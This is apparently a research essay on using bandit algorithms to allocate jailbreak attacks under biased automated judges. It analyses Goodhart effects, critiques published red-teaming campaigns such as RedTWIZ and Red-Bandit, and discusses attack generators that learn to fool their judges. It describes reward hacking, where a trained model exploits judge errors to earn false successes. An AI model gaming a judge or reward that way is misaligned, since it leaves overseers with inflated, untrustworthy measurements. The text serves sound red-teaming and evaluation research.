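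The last column shows the two kinds of inflation. After 10 trials of each strategy, the winner's score is 20 points above its true rate on average. About 8 of those points come from luck and 12 from the judge's bias. After 1,000 trials, luck adds almost nothing, but the bias adds 18 points because the tester nearly always chooses the strategy that the judge overrates most.

A more efficient algorithm makes the final choice slightly worse. With 300 trials, equal testing gives each strategy 100 and chooses A 13% of the time. Successive Rejects tests each strategy 75 times, drops C, and continues until A and B have 112 trials each in total. It chooses A 12% of the time.

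The expected true rate rises and then falls only because the judge ranks C correctly but puts A and B in the wrong order. Without C, the rate would start at 25% and fall from the first trial. If the judge ranked all three strategies correctly, the rate would rise towards 30%. The extra testing does less damage here than the judge's bias. Going from 10 trials to 1,000 lowers the expected true rate by 3.2 points, but even at the best budget it is 6.8 points below A's true rate.

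### Longer lists of attacks

A tester can also optimise harder by trying more attacks. Suppose the attacks' true values and biases are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and have variances σ² and τ² respectively. Suppose the tester also runs enough trials to make sampling noise negligible.

Part of each attack's score reflects its true value and part reflects bias. The share of the variance in scores that comes from true values is σ²/(σ² + τ²), so an attack with score m has an expected true value of m times that share. The highest of K scores is on average √(σ² + τ²) · z_K, where z_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. Multiplying the two gives the expected true value of the chosen attack:

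σ²/√(σ² + τ²) · z_K.

With σ = τ = 1 and ten attacks, this is 1.09. A tester who could see the true values would get 1.54.

To put this in success rates, suppose the average attack works 20% of the time and σ and τ are both 5 percentage points.

| Number of attacks | Chosen attack's true rate | Best attack's true rate | Chosen attack's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.4% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 30 | 27.2% | 30.2% | 34.4% |
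| 100 | 28.9% | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| 1,000 | 31.5% | 36.2% | 42.9% |

A longer list still helps, although the chosen attack falls further behind the best one and its score becomes more inflated.

In this model, more trials also raise the chosen attack's expected true value. Sampling noise adds to the error variance, so the denominator becomes √(σ² + τ² + v/n), where v is the variance of a single verdict and n is the number of trials per attack. This is consistent with the three-strategy example because that example has one particular set of biases, while the normal model averages over many possible sets, and in most of them the judge's ranking is more informative than chance. A tester who knows nothing about which attacks the judge overrates, but has good reason to believe this model, should use the whole budget.

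*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. In the table, this correction moves every score halfway back towards 20%. The estimates improve, but the ranking doesn't change, so the tester chooses the same attack.

The correction changes the choice only if the judge is known to be more reliable on some attacks than on others. Suppose one attack scores 40%, and the judge's bias on attacks of that type has a standard deviation of 10 points. A second attack scores 32%, and the judge's bias on its type has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The corrected estimates are 24% and 29.6%, so the tester should choose the second attack.

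### Errors that favour weak attacks

So far the biases have had nothing to do with the true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They work out the average true value of all options whose score exceeds a high threshold, when the true values and errors are normal with covariance c. The same reasoning for the best of K attacks gives

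(σ² + c)/√(σ² + τ² + 2c) · z_K.

If c is below −σ², the result is negative, and longer lists lead to worse choices. Suppose σ is 5 points, τ is 10 points and the correlation between true value and bias is −0.75. On average, a randomly chosen attack works 20% of the time, the highest-scoring of 10 attacks works 17.3% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 works 15.6% of the time.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true values vary more than the errors, which rules this reversal out. A judge that is better than chance and has the same error rates on every attack can't produce it either, because attacks that succeed more often will also score higher on average. The reversal requires false alarms to be much more common on weak attacks than on strong ones. That could happen if the weak attacks mostly produce responses that are garbled or only appear to cooperate, which some judges mistake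 for success.

### Rare but very large errors

The shape of the error distribution matters as well as the size of the errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal or exponential distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how the average true value of options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, assuming that errors are independent of true values. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and the true values have no upper limit, this average grows without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the average falls back to that of all options, as if the tester had chosen at random.

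An extremely high score usually requires both a high true value and a favourable error when errors are light-tailed. If errors are heavy-tailed, the score is more likely to come from one enormous error, which gives no information about the true value.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the true value of the selected options can rise and then fall as selection by score becomes stricter. In the paper's example, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law. For such errors, the paper suggests as a rule of thumb that keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. Picking one attack from a library of 30 keeps 1/30 of the options, so by this rule the correlation needs to be at least about 0.9994.

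Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so a judge's bias can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but rare large errors have a similar effect. Suppose true success rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the judge scores attacks correctly except for a random 1% of them, whose responses it always marks as successful. If the list contains one of these attacks, it gets the top score of 100%, although its expected true rate is only 20%.

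The winner's expected true rate is 27.0% with 10 attacks and 27.6% with 20, but it falls to 24.6% with 100 and 20.1% with 500, because a list of 500 almost certainly contains at least one attack that the judge scores too highly. This is an extremal failure, so a tester who checked the judge on a few ordinary attacks would probably find no errors.

Ma and Zhao prove general results about this problem. If a fraction p of candidates have badly inflated scores, the chance that the winner is one of them can be on the order of N × p. They also show that a model can predict almost perfectly on average and still pick the worst candidate.

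Errors that depend on the true value can be even more damaging. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, yet stronger selection makes the true value of the selected option fall without limit. The worst options in their case have the errors with the heaviest tails, so they produce the most extreme scores. With a fixed list of attacks, the loss is limited because the tester can't do worse than the weakest attack on the list.

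There is little evidence on which kind of error attack judges make. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score text for training, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. But they think the errors of such models probably aren't independent of true quality. They also didn't test attack judges.

### Attack generators that learn from the judge

Some arms are *attack generators* rather than fixed attacks. These are language models that write attacks and can learn from the judge's verdicts. Reinforcement learning makes a generator produce more of whatever the judge rewards, so the generator's bias can change during training.

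Suppose that at first 10% of a generator's attempts lead to real harm, 1% lead to harmless responses that fool the judge, and 89% fail clearly. The judge accepts as successes 90% of the first kind, 98% of the second and 5% of the third. At each training step, the share of each kind is multiplied by e raised to the judge's acceptance rate for it, and the shares are then rescaled to total 100%.

| Training step | True success rate | Judged success rate |
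|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% |
| 7 | 83% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 93% |
| 50 | 15% | 97% |

Training first replaces clear failures with both real and false successes, so both become more common. Once few failures remain, one can grow only by displacing the other, and the judge accepts false successes slightly more often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about training on automatically checked answers. The acceptance rate counts both correct answers and wrongly accepted ones, so it can rise while the share of correct answers falls.

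In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested which flaws a model learns to exploit first. They trained a small model to solve mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept meaningless answers, such as a single bracket, as correct. For each of 14 such patterns, they calculated an "exposure" by multiplying how often the model produced the pattern before training by how often the judge accepted it.

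The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs. In one follow-up test, the judge accepted the winning pattern 61% of the time and the other pattern 90% of the time, but the model produced the winning pattern several times as often. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first one, as in the calculation above.

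Lyu and colleagues had to plant these patterns in the model by fine-tuning. The original model produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs without the planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a false success was often the only rewarded answer in its group. Real successes are also rare in attacks on a well-defended model, so such attacks may resemble the hard problems, but the study didn't test attacks.

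Evidence from red-teaming is more limited. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attack generator against the safety filters of a financial-services system. The judge, the language model Opus 4.8, marked some attacks as breaking one policy when they had done something else undesirable. The researchers picked out 274 attacks that had been marked successful but whose explanations looked suspicious. One author reviewed them by hand and found that none had achieved its goal.

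These false successes show that the training signal was sometimes wrong, but not how often. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the generator learned to exploit these errors. A second automated judge rejected 223 of the 274, so 51 would still have earned a reward with that check in place.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, found that a generator trained for a single goal, with one automated detector as the reward, produced simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often. When they trained with many goals and a separate grading rubric for each, they found no significant examples of exploitation.

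Their results also show how much a success rate can depend on the goals and the measure. On the training goals, the best generator succeeded 85% of the time and the untrained model 34%, according to a language-model judge using the same kind of rubric as in training. On new goals, measured by separate detectors, the rates were 29% and 21%. Much of the difference between the two sets of figures may be due to harder goals or stricter detectors, so it doesn't prove that the generator exploited its judge. Still, the 85% is not a rate of confirmed harm.

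*A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they optimised their prompts and found no clear increase in human-rated harmfulness. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so the results don't establish that optimisation made the attacks better at fooling the judges. JailJudge was worst at telling harmful Llama-3.1-8B responses from harmless ones when the attack was GCG-REINFORCE, which optimises directly against a judge's feedback, and best when it was GCG, the version without that feedback.

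A system can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated prompt optimiser whose judge gave extra credit for certain keywords. The optimiser began wrapping every explanation in standard text full of those words, which raised the score without adding substance. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 ways of deliberately manipulating language-model judges and found significant vulnerabilities across tasks. None of the eight defences it evaluated offered the best balance of robustness, usefulness and cost.

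The guarantees for UCB and Successive Rejects don't apply to an arm that learns, because its success rate isn't fixed. If the generator learns from every trial, the algorithm may also help it exploit the judge faster. A generator that starts to fool the judge scores higher, so the algorithm gives it more trials, and each trial is another chance to learn what the judge accepts.

### When to stop optimising

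If the true value rises and then falls, the tester could try to stop near the peak. In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues proposed a stopping rule for reinforcement learning, based on a geometric explanation of why the true value falls. Their idea applies directly to the three-strategy example.

A *policy* is a set of probabilities for choosing A, B and C. All possible policies form a triangle with one strategy at each corner and uniform random choice in the middle. Optimising the judged success rate moves the policy across the triangle in the direction that increases that rate fastest.

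1. From the middle, this direction leads away from C and towards B. A's probability rises a little as well. The path reaches the edge of the triangle when C's probability is zero, A's is 42.5% and B's is 57.5%. The true success rate has risen from 18.3% to 24.3%.
2. The path can't continue through the edge, so it turns and follows the edge towards B. The judged rate keeps rising, but the true rate now falls, and it reaches 20% at the corner.

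The true and judged success rates agree about the first part of the path and disagree about the second. To measure the overall disagreement, Karwowski and colleagues subtract the average from each set of rates, treat the results as two vectors, and take the angle between them. In the example, the angle is 38 degrees.

Their rule requires an upper limit on this angle. It stops the optimiser when the judged rate gained per unit of distance falls below the length of the judged arrow times the sine of that limit. With a limit of 38 degrees, the threshold is 0.130. The gain per unit of distance is 0.211 on the first part of the path and 0.053 on the second, so the optimiser stops where the path turns.

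In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. But it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle limit could start to fall, and this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the example, if the judge is right and B really works 38% of the time, stopping at the turn would give a success rate of 34.8%, a loss of 3.2 points.

More seriously, the tester doesn't know the angle, because computing it requires the true success rates. If the tester assumed a limit below about 15 degrees, the rule would continue past the turn all the way to B. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements where these are available.

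Stopping after a set number of trials has the same weakness. B's score is consistent with a true rate of either 20% or about 39%, and the verdicts alone can't distinguish the two. Compared with continuing, stopping after 10 trials of each strategy gains about 3 points if the true rate is 20%, but loses about 4 if it is about 39%.

Limiting the number of trials is also a crude way to limit optimisation. After 10 trials of each strategy, the tester still chooses C 2% of the time and decides between A and B partly by luck. It would be better to run enough trials to rule out C with confidence, then choose between A and B without the judge. A tester who has an upper bound on the judge's bias can do this by treating strategies as tied when their scores differ by less than twice that bound. A then remains a candidate for expert review.

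Early stopping suits attack generators better, because their bias can grow with training, and an earlier version may really be the better attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues got the best results on the training goals after three passes through the training data, but success on some new goals peaked earlier. They suspect that the generator was overfitting to its training goals after the first pass.

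Testers can't easily know in advance when to stop. *SimHack* (2026) analysed 325 training runs on coding tasks and found that a model's initial tendency to exploit its reward was not enough to predict when exploitation would begin, because the timing also depended on the training settings and on chance. A stopping point that worked for one generator may therefore be too late for the next, and the tester needs a check other than the training judge to detect this.

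## What published bandit campaigns did and how they checked their rewards

Three published red-teaming systems used bandit algorithms, and each checked its results differently. *RedTWIZ* used its own judges to guide its attacks, then entered a competition whose organisers decided which attacks had worked. *Red-Bandit* used one safety classifier as the reward and two other automated measures for the final results. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* used the same success label for the reward and the final results. A final measure can expose errors in the reward only if it makes different errors. To establish real harm, it must be closer to expert judgement than the reward was, and a measure can meet either condition without meeting the other.

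### Seven strategies and four planners

A team from NOVA University in Lisbon built RedTWIZ for a 2025 competition in which five university teams attacked coding assistants that five other teams had built. Under the rules described in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), each attacker had 200 scored conversations with each defender, of up to five exchanges each. From the second tournament on, attackers also had 200 unscored conversations beforehand to probe each defender for weaknesses. Teams couldn't adjust their systems by hand between the two stages, but the systems could adapt automatically.

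The RedTWIZ team treated its seven attack strategies as arms and practiced on three general-purpose models. It divided 200 probing conversations equally among the strategies, then let a planner allocate 200 more. It compared four planners: round robin (uniform allocation), epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.3, Thompson sampling, and UCB with an exploration constant of 2, which corresponds to α = 8 in the formula given earlier. The reward was the verdict of the team's own judges.

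The table gives the second-stage results on Llama 3.1 8B, as successes out of trials.

| Strategy | Round robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility Coding Exploit | 16/29 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 0/0 |
| Security Events Exploit | 23/29 | 8/9 | 30/35 | 15/22 |
| Code Completion | 24/28 | 126/147 | 51/57 | 105/121 |
| Code Translation | 27/29 | 9/11 | 23/28 | 2/2 |
| RedTreez | 25/28 | 8/10 | 11/13 | 0/0 |
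| Red-DAT | 24/29 | 4/7 | 30/36 | 22/27 |
| MRT-Ferret | 25/28 | 10/10 | 20/27 | 24/28 |
| Total | 164/200 | 170/200 | 168/200 | 168/200 |

The published total for round robin is 156 successes, or 78%, but its rows add up to 164, or 82%. Using the row counts, the adaptive planners lead round robin by only 2 or 3 percentage points, with a standard error of almost 4 points, so there is no good evidence that adaptive planning helped on this model.

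Thompson sampling never tried Utility Coding Exploit or RedTreez in the second stage. Dropping Utility Coding Exploit looks sensible, since it succeeded in 24 of 39 conversations (62%) in the other three runs. RedTreez succeeded in 44 of 51 (86%), almost the same as the 87% for Code Completion, which got 121 of Thompson sampling's 200 trials. RedTreez probably had bad luck in the probing stage.

This adds almost no regret, because the strategies are nearly tied. Pooled over the four runs, the top four are within about 2 points of each other. But it would mislead anyone who read the allocation as a ranking of the model's weaknesses. Telling apart two strategies that succeed 87% and 85% of the time, at two standard errors, would take about 2,400 trials of each.

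The choice of planner mattered much more on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the strategies differed more. Round robin succeeded in 29% of conversations, epsilon-greedy in 57%, UCB in 65.5% and Thompson sampling in 70.5%. Thompson sampling gave 198 of its 200 trials to RedTreez, and UCB gave it 136. On Amazon Nova Pro, round robin reached 80% and the adaptive planners between 85% and 87.5%.

The team chose UCB for the tournament because it kept using a wider range of strategies, even though Thompson sampling did better on Claude. Variety mattered because the organisers multiplied each team's success rate by a score for how varied its successful conversations were. The planner's reward had no term for variety, so the team accounted for it by choosing the algorithm that explores more.

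For the third tournament, the team added a second bandit to choose among ten categories of harmful request. In rehearsal, epsilon-greedy favoured one category (24% of its trials) and Thompson sampling favoured another (27%). Overall success was between 84% and 87.5% for all four category planners, and these differences are again within sampling error.

### The judges behind the rehearsal scores

The judge for malicious code was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a precision of 0.882, meaning that 88.2% of the conversations it marked as successes were successes. Its recall (sensitivity) was 0.750. Given the mix of labels in the team's data, these figures imply a specificity of about 0.86 and a J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of about 0.6.

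The team chose this judge for its precision, reasoning that false alarms would send the planner after weaknesses that didn't exist. Choosing by J would have selected the same judge. The runner-up, CodeBERT, had a better F1 score and a recall of 0.941, but its J was about 0.5. An untuned Llama 3.3 70B caught almost every success but also flagged roughly 85% of harmless conversations, so its J was about 0.14.

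These error rates come from a random tenth of the labelled conversations, about 145 examples, with all strategies pooled, so they can't be used to tell whether the judge was biased toward some strategies. They are also inconsistent with the rehearsal scores. A judge that flags 75% of successes and 14% of failures can't mark more than 75% of attempts as successful on average, yet the rehearsals reported 78% to 87.5% on two models. Either the error rates were different on those conversations, or the team combined several verdicts per conversation. The team also had a second judge, for malicious explanations, with a recall of 0.669 and an implied specificity of about 0.88. If a flag from either judge counted as a success and their errors were independent, about a quarter of harmless conversations would have been marked as successes.

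RedTreez's success rate of over 70% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs particular caution because it was measured with the model and the team's judges that RedTreez had been optimised for. RedTreez built its conversation tree by attacking that model and favoured branches that the judges had marked as successful. In the second tournament, the planner used RedTreez in only 8 of 1,000 conversations. The team attributes this to defenders refusing its unusual opening prompts, so the change of target may explain the decline even if the judges made no errors.

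Red-DAT had a somewhat better check because the team trained it against the HarmBench classifier but evaluated it with their own judges. Training raised its success rate by 5 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 1 to 5 points on three other models. These small gains carried over to judges that had not supplied the training reward.

### What the official score adds

RedTWIZ scored 34.93% in the second tournament, the second-highest result among the attackers. In rehearsal, it had scored 78–87.5% on two models and 29–70.5% on a third. The difference is not a measure of judge bias, because the targets had changed from general-purpose models to five systems trained specifically to resist these attacks. The team had also replaced one of the seven strategies, and the official figure includes the adjustment for variety (the unadjusted average was about 36.5%). Measuring the judges' error would require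 both sets of verdicts on the same conversations.

The official labels came from a two-step procedure. First, a static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, checked any Python code in the defender's replies. If it found a vulnerability of at least medium severity, the attack counted as a success. Otherwise, three cybersecurity experts read the conversation and the majority decided. Checking all the code for malice would have been slow and error-prone, so the experts judged the attacker's intent instead. If the request was malicious and the defender answered with any code, malicious or not, the attack counted as a success.

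The result is a good measure of whether the defender complied but a weaker measure of harm. About four fifths of RedTWIZ's successes came from the analysis tool, including all 60 against Defender 1, where the experts found none in the other conversations. Insecure code is a real fault in a coding assistant, but a tester checking whether the assistant helps with cyberattacks would want to count it separately.

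The official score was also not fully independent of the planner's reward, because the team trained its code judge on labels from the same tool and the same kind of expert panel, collected in earlier rounds. If the tool tends to flag harmless code from certain strategies, the judge has probably learned to do so too. The official score can show where the judge differed from the organisers, but it can't reveal the organisers' own errors.

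Even so, the tournament data are the closest thing to a test of how a judge affects allocation. The table shows how many conversations the planner gave each of the four main strategies, with the official success rate in brackets.

| Defender | Utility Coding Exploit | Code Completion | Code Translation | Red-DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 (25.2%) | 2 (0%) | 69 (43.5%) | 0 |
| 2 | 32 (21.8%) | 42 (28.6%) | 74 (16.2%) | 49 (28.5%) |
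| 3 | 42 (16.7%) | 31 (25.8%) | 127 (63.0%) | 0 |
| 4 | 37 (54.0%) | 37 (54.0%) | 73 (76.7%) | 48 (66.7%) |
| 5 | 74 (12.2%) | 69 (17.4%) | 45 (20.0%) | 12 (8.3%) |

The strategy the planner favoured was the best by the official labels against only two of the five defenders, Defenders 3 and 4. Against Defender 2, it was the worst of the four strategies. Some of this is chance, but the result for Defender 1 is harder to attribute to chance, because Code Translation beat Utility Coding Exploit by 18 points, about two and a half standard errors, yet got far fewer conversations.

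UCB gives a smaller bonus to an arm with more trials, so it keeps choosing that arm only while the arm's recorded success rate is higher. The planner must therefore have recorded a higher success rate for Utility Coding Exploit. Luck in the probing stage could hardly explain this if the judges had agreed with the official labels. Each strategy had about 29 probing conversations. Even if Code Translation had failed in all of its conversations, Utility Coding Exploit would have needed to succeed in more than half of its own, which is twice its later success rate.

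The judges may have overrated Utility Coding Exploit, or underrated Code Translation, by enough to reverse their order. Or the planner may have relied much more on the probing results than on what happened during the tournament. The team didn't publish its judges' verdicts on the tournament conversations, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

### Agreement between automated measures

Red-Bandit's arms are ten attack styles, such as slang or role play. For each style, the researchers trained a small add-on to the language model Mistral-7B to write prompts in that style. They rewarded the add-on when the safety classifier Llama Guard classified the prompt itself as unsafe. During an attack, a smaller version of Llama Guard scores the target's response, and the bandit algorithm, either UCB or epsilon-greedy, uses this score as its reward. The budget is 10 or 20 attempts per harmful request,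 and one success is enough.

For the main results, the researchers used about 100 requests from the AdvBench dataset and counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. With ten attempts per request, the UCB version's success rate was 99% to 100% on three open-weight models, 98.1% on GPT-3.5-turbo, 92.2% on GPT-4o-mini and 93.3% on GPT-4o. On a second dataset, HarmBench, they judged success with that benchmark's own classifier. The UCB version's success rate there was 51% to 88% with ten attempts and 70.5% to 95% with twenty, depending on the target.

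The paper, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026, argues that success on both measures shows no sign of reward hacking, because a system that had only learned to exploit Llama Guard would have failed on measures independent of it.

High success rates on the target's responses are reasonable evidence against one kind of failure. The generators learned to write prompts that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe, and such prompts could easily have been useless against a real target. The high success rates make it unlikely that the prompts were useless or that the bandit was optimizing for a quirk found only in Llama Guard.

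The argument fails for errors that the measures share. Suppose 40% of the responses to style A are harmful, 10% are cooperative but harmless, and 50% are refusals. For style B, the shares are 20%, 70% and 10%. Suppose also that a safety classifier flags 90% of the harmful responses, half of the harmless cooperative ones and 2% of the refusals, while keyword matching passes all the harmful and cooperative responses and wrongly passes 6% of the refusals.

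| Style | Really harmful | Classifier's success rate | Keyword success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 42% | 53% |
| B | 20% | 53% | 91% |

A bandit rewarded by the classifier would choose B, although A is twice as likely to produce harm. Checking the choice with keyword matching would not reveal the error, because keyword matching also ranks B above A, even though neither measure was trained on the other.

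Some evidence suggests that real judges share errors. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear correlation between human ratings and judge scores, even after averaging several judges' scores. Averaging would have helped if the judges' errors had been unrelated.

Keyword matching is also a proxy for the true objective, and a cruder one than the reward it is supposed to check. Allowing ten attempts per request makes false alarms more likely. If errors are independent and occur at the 6% rate that Davis and colleagues found for generic refusals, a model that refused all ten attempts would still count as broken 46% of the time. For the two targets tested under both measures, UCB's success rate with ten attempts was lower under the classifier than under keyword matching. It fell from 100% to 80.5% for Vicuna-7B and from 99% to 65.5% for Llama 2 7B. The requests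 also differed, so the measure may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers left out a third measure, GPT-4o's judgement, which earlier work had used for the same kind of attack. They say GPT-4o often classified successful attacks as safe. In the one example in their appendix, the request was for a plan to steal a car, and the target answered with general advice on how to study vehicle theft. The advice was to define the scope, gather data from government reports and analyse the data. GPT-4o classified this response as safe, which the researchers consider a mistake because they think the response effectively fulfils the request. I think GPT-4o was right, since nobody could steal a car with that advice, but keyword matching would have counted the response as a successful attack.

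One example can't show how often GPT-4o was wrong, and the appendix has no human labels that could. Leaving out the judge that disagreed also makes the agreement between the two remaining measures less convincing, since it results partly from that choice. A small set of expert labels on the disputed responses would have been much more informative than either including or excluding GPT-4o.

A better test of reward hacking is whether *gains* on the reward carry over to the other measure, and the paper has two such comparisons. In the first, the researchers attacked Llama 3.1 8B with and without the bandit and counted first-attempt successes by keyword matching. The bandit raised the success rate from 38.5% to 50.9% with untrained generators and from 55.8% to 58.7% with trained ones. On about 100 requests, the gain with untrained generators is a little under two standard errors, and the gain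 with trained ones could easily be chance.

The second comparison, from a separate experiment, is less reassuring. The researchers trained one generator on Llama Guard's verdicts on prompts and another on its verdicts on the target's responses. The second generator did worse under the HarmBench classifier, although its reward sounds closer to the goal. It succeeded on 46% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, against 56% for the first, and on 76% of requests to a Qwen model, against 82%. It could have overfitted to Llama Guard's judgement of responses, or its reward could have been harder to learn from because most responses early in training are refusals.

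The researchers also propose using the bandit's allocation to diagnose the target's weaknesses. Their two algorithms gave the same diagnosis for only one of four targets. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang in 45.8% of its attempts, while UCB used it in 7.3%, level with its least-used styles. Epsilon-greedy can settle early on any style that does well, so the style it uses most may be only one of several good ones. A tester who wants a diagnosis should report each style's success rate with a confidence interval, though both would reflect only what Llama Guard classifies as success.

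### Old success rates go stale

Unlike Red-Bandit and RedTWIZ, the study of attack scheduling started with a success rate for each of its 30 attacks, measured on 50 requests. The researchers then tested each scheduling method on 100 other requests, with up to five attempts per request.

Each method orders the attacks before a request begins, and attempts continue until one succeeds or five have failed. The simplest method always follows the historical ranking. A second asks GPT-4o to adjust the ranking for each request, using short descriptions of the attacks and the target. Thompson sampling starts from the historical rates and updates them after each request. The fourth method combines GPT-4o's ranking with feedback from earlier requests. The table gives the share of requests on which each method broke through GPT-5.2 within five attempts, without a defence and with each of three defences.

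| Defence | Historical ranking | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o's ranking | GPT-4o's ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77.6% | 79% | 79.8% |
| Backtranslation | 62% | 62.2% | 67% | 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 51% | 54.8% | 54% | 55% |
| LlamaGuard | 19% | 25.4% | 28% | 34.6% |

When the old success rates are still accurate, feedback adds little and exploration wastes attempts. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the historical ranking succeeded on the first attempt for 92% of requests and Thompson sampling for 86.2%. With the LlamaGuard detector in place, the ranking was out of date and feedback helped. The best method recovered 15.6 of the 58 points lost, and about 9 of those came from GPT-4o's ranking before any feedback. Thompson sampling recovered 6.4 points, but its result varied by 7 points with the order of the requests.

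The results don't include the best possible order, so it's unclear how much of the loss was recoverable. They also don't include a random order under the defences, so we can't tell whether the stale ranking was still better than no ranking. Without a defence, attacks tried in a random order succeeded on only 19% of requests to GPT-5.2, so an accurate ranking helped a great deal there.

An old success rate is a second proxy, on top of the judge. If h_i is the historical rate of attack i, its error can be split in two:

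h_i − θ_i = (h_i − m_i) + (m_i − θ_i).

The first part is staleness, the difference between the old rate and the rate the judge would report now. The second is the judge's bias. New trials reduce staleness because they measure m_i, but they don't affect the bias.

The prior in the Thompson sampling method is weak enough to fade quickly. An attack with a historical success rate of 80% starts at Beta(5, 2), so the old record counts for about as much as seven trials. Ten straight failures lower the attack's estimated rate from 71% to 29%. Finding attacks that the old record underrates takes longer. An attack with a historical rate of 10% starts with an estimate of 21%, and an overrated attack that starts at 71% needs about 17 straight failures to fall below that. With ten such overrated attacks, this takes about 170 attempts, a third or more of the whole campaign, although random draws will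 sometimes select the underrated attack earlier.

Feedback affects the combined method even less. The attack GPT-4o ranks first gets 30 points, the second gets 29 and so on, and the feedback term adds the logarithm of (1 + successes)/(1 + failures). An attack that failed on all 100 requests would lose only 4.6 points, equivalent to fewer than five places in GPT-4o's ranking. An attack that GPT-4o always ranked 20th could never reach the top five. The method did best in this study because GPT-4o's ranking was informative, but it would adapt slowly to a target for which that ranking was wrong.

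Stopping at the first success on each request creates another bias, even with a perfect judge. Suppose that half of the requests are easy and half are hard, and that any attack works on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Every attack then has a true success rate of 50%. If one attack always goes first, its recorded rate is 50%. The attack that goes second gets only the requests on which the first has failed, and 90% of those are hard, so its recorded rate is 18%. An attack that starts late in the order will therefore look weak even if it is as good as the others. Thompson sampling reduces the problem by varying the order, and a tester could remove it by comparing attacks only on requests where each went first.

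The same success label serves as feedback and as the final result, and the main text names no judge that assigns it, so the study has no independent check. This matters most under the detector, because blocking harmful responses leaves a larger share of false positives among the marked successes. For example, if 40% of responses are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 92% of the marked successes are real. If a detector then blocks 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones, the judged success rate drops from 39% to about 6%, and only 57% of the marked successes are real. The feedback could then shift attempts towards attacks that get past the detector but produce nothing harmful.

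### The missing measurement

None of these three studies reports judge bias for each arm or works out how that bias changed the allocation. RedTWIZ reports its judges' error rates pooled across all strategies. Red-Bandit compares automated measures with each other, and the scheduling study has only one measure. Such omissions are common. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that jailbreaking studies rarely report the judge's performance separately even for each target model.

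A small difference in a judge's error rates between two options can reverse their ranking even when the sample is large. Schultzberg calculates that with 1,000 tasks per option, a judge that is 3 points less sensitive to the better option's outputs reverses a true lead of 1.6 points 58% of the time. RedTWIZ's planner often gave a strategy fewer than 50 conversations, so it could have detected only much larger gaps between strategies. Reversing those gaps would take larger differences in the judge's error rates, but the judges discussed earlier sometimes show differences that large.

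Other work covers parts of the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures judge accuracy for each attack against human labels, but doesn't use a bandit. Xu and colleagues choose comparisons adaptively under an explicit model of the judge's bias, but they study answer quality. Ao and colleagues account for each arm's bias when allocating trials, but apply their algorithm to customer service. A brief search in December 2026 found no red-teaming study that measures both the bias for each attack and its effect on allocation.

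Such a study would need judge verdicts and expert labels on the same responses for every strategy. The researchers could then estimate each b_i and rerun the bandit with the expert labels as the reward to see which strategies would have gained or lost trials. The RedTWIZ team has much of the data, since its judges guided the second tournament and the organisers labelled all 1,000 of its conversations. Comparing the two sets of labels for each strategy would show whether the judges misled the planner about Defender 1, by the organisers' definition of success.

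## Using human audits to correct the proxy

A tester who can pay for some expert labels can combine them with the judge's scores. Let F be the judge's verdict on an attempt, and let Y now stand for the label that an expert gives the same response in an audit. For every attack,

θ_i = E[F] + E[Y − F].

The first average is the judged success rate, m_i, which the tester can estimate from many attempts without audits. The second is the average correction, −b_i, which does require audits to estimate. Statisticians call this kind of estimator *prediction-powered* because predictions supply most of the data and a few trusted labels remove their bias.

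In the three-strategy example, the true success rates of A and B are 30% and 20%, but the judge's labels give 30.5% and 38%. If experts audit 100 randomly chosen attempts with B, they will find about 20 false alarms and 2 missed successes. The average correction is therefore about −0.18, which lowers B's estimated success rate from 38% to about 20%. In 100 attempts with A, they will find 3 or 4 false alarms and about 3 missed successes, so the correction is close to zero.

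### Correcting with error rates instead

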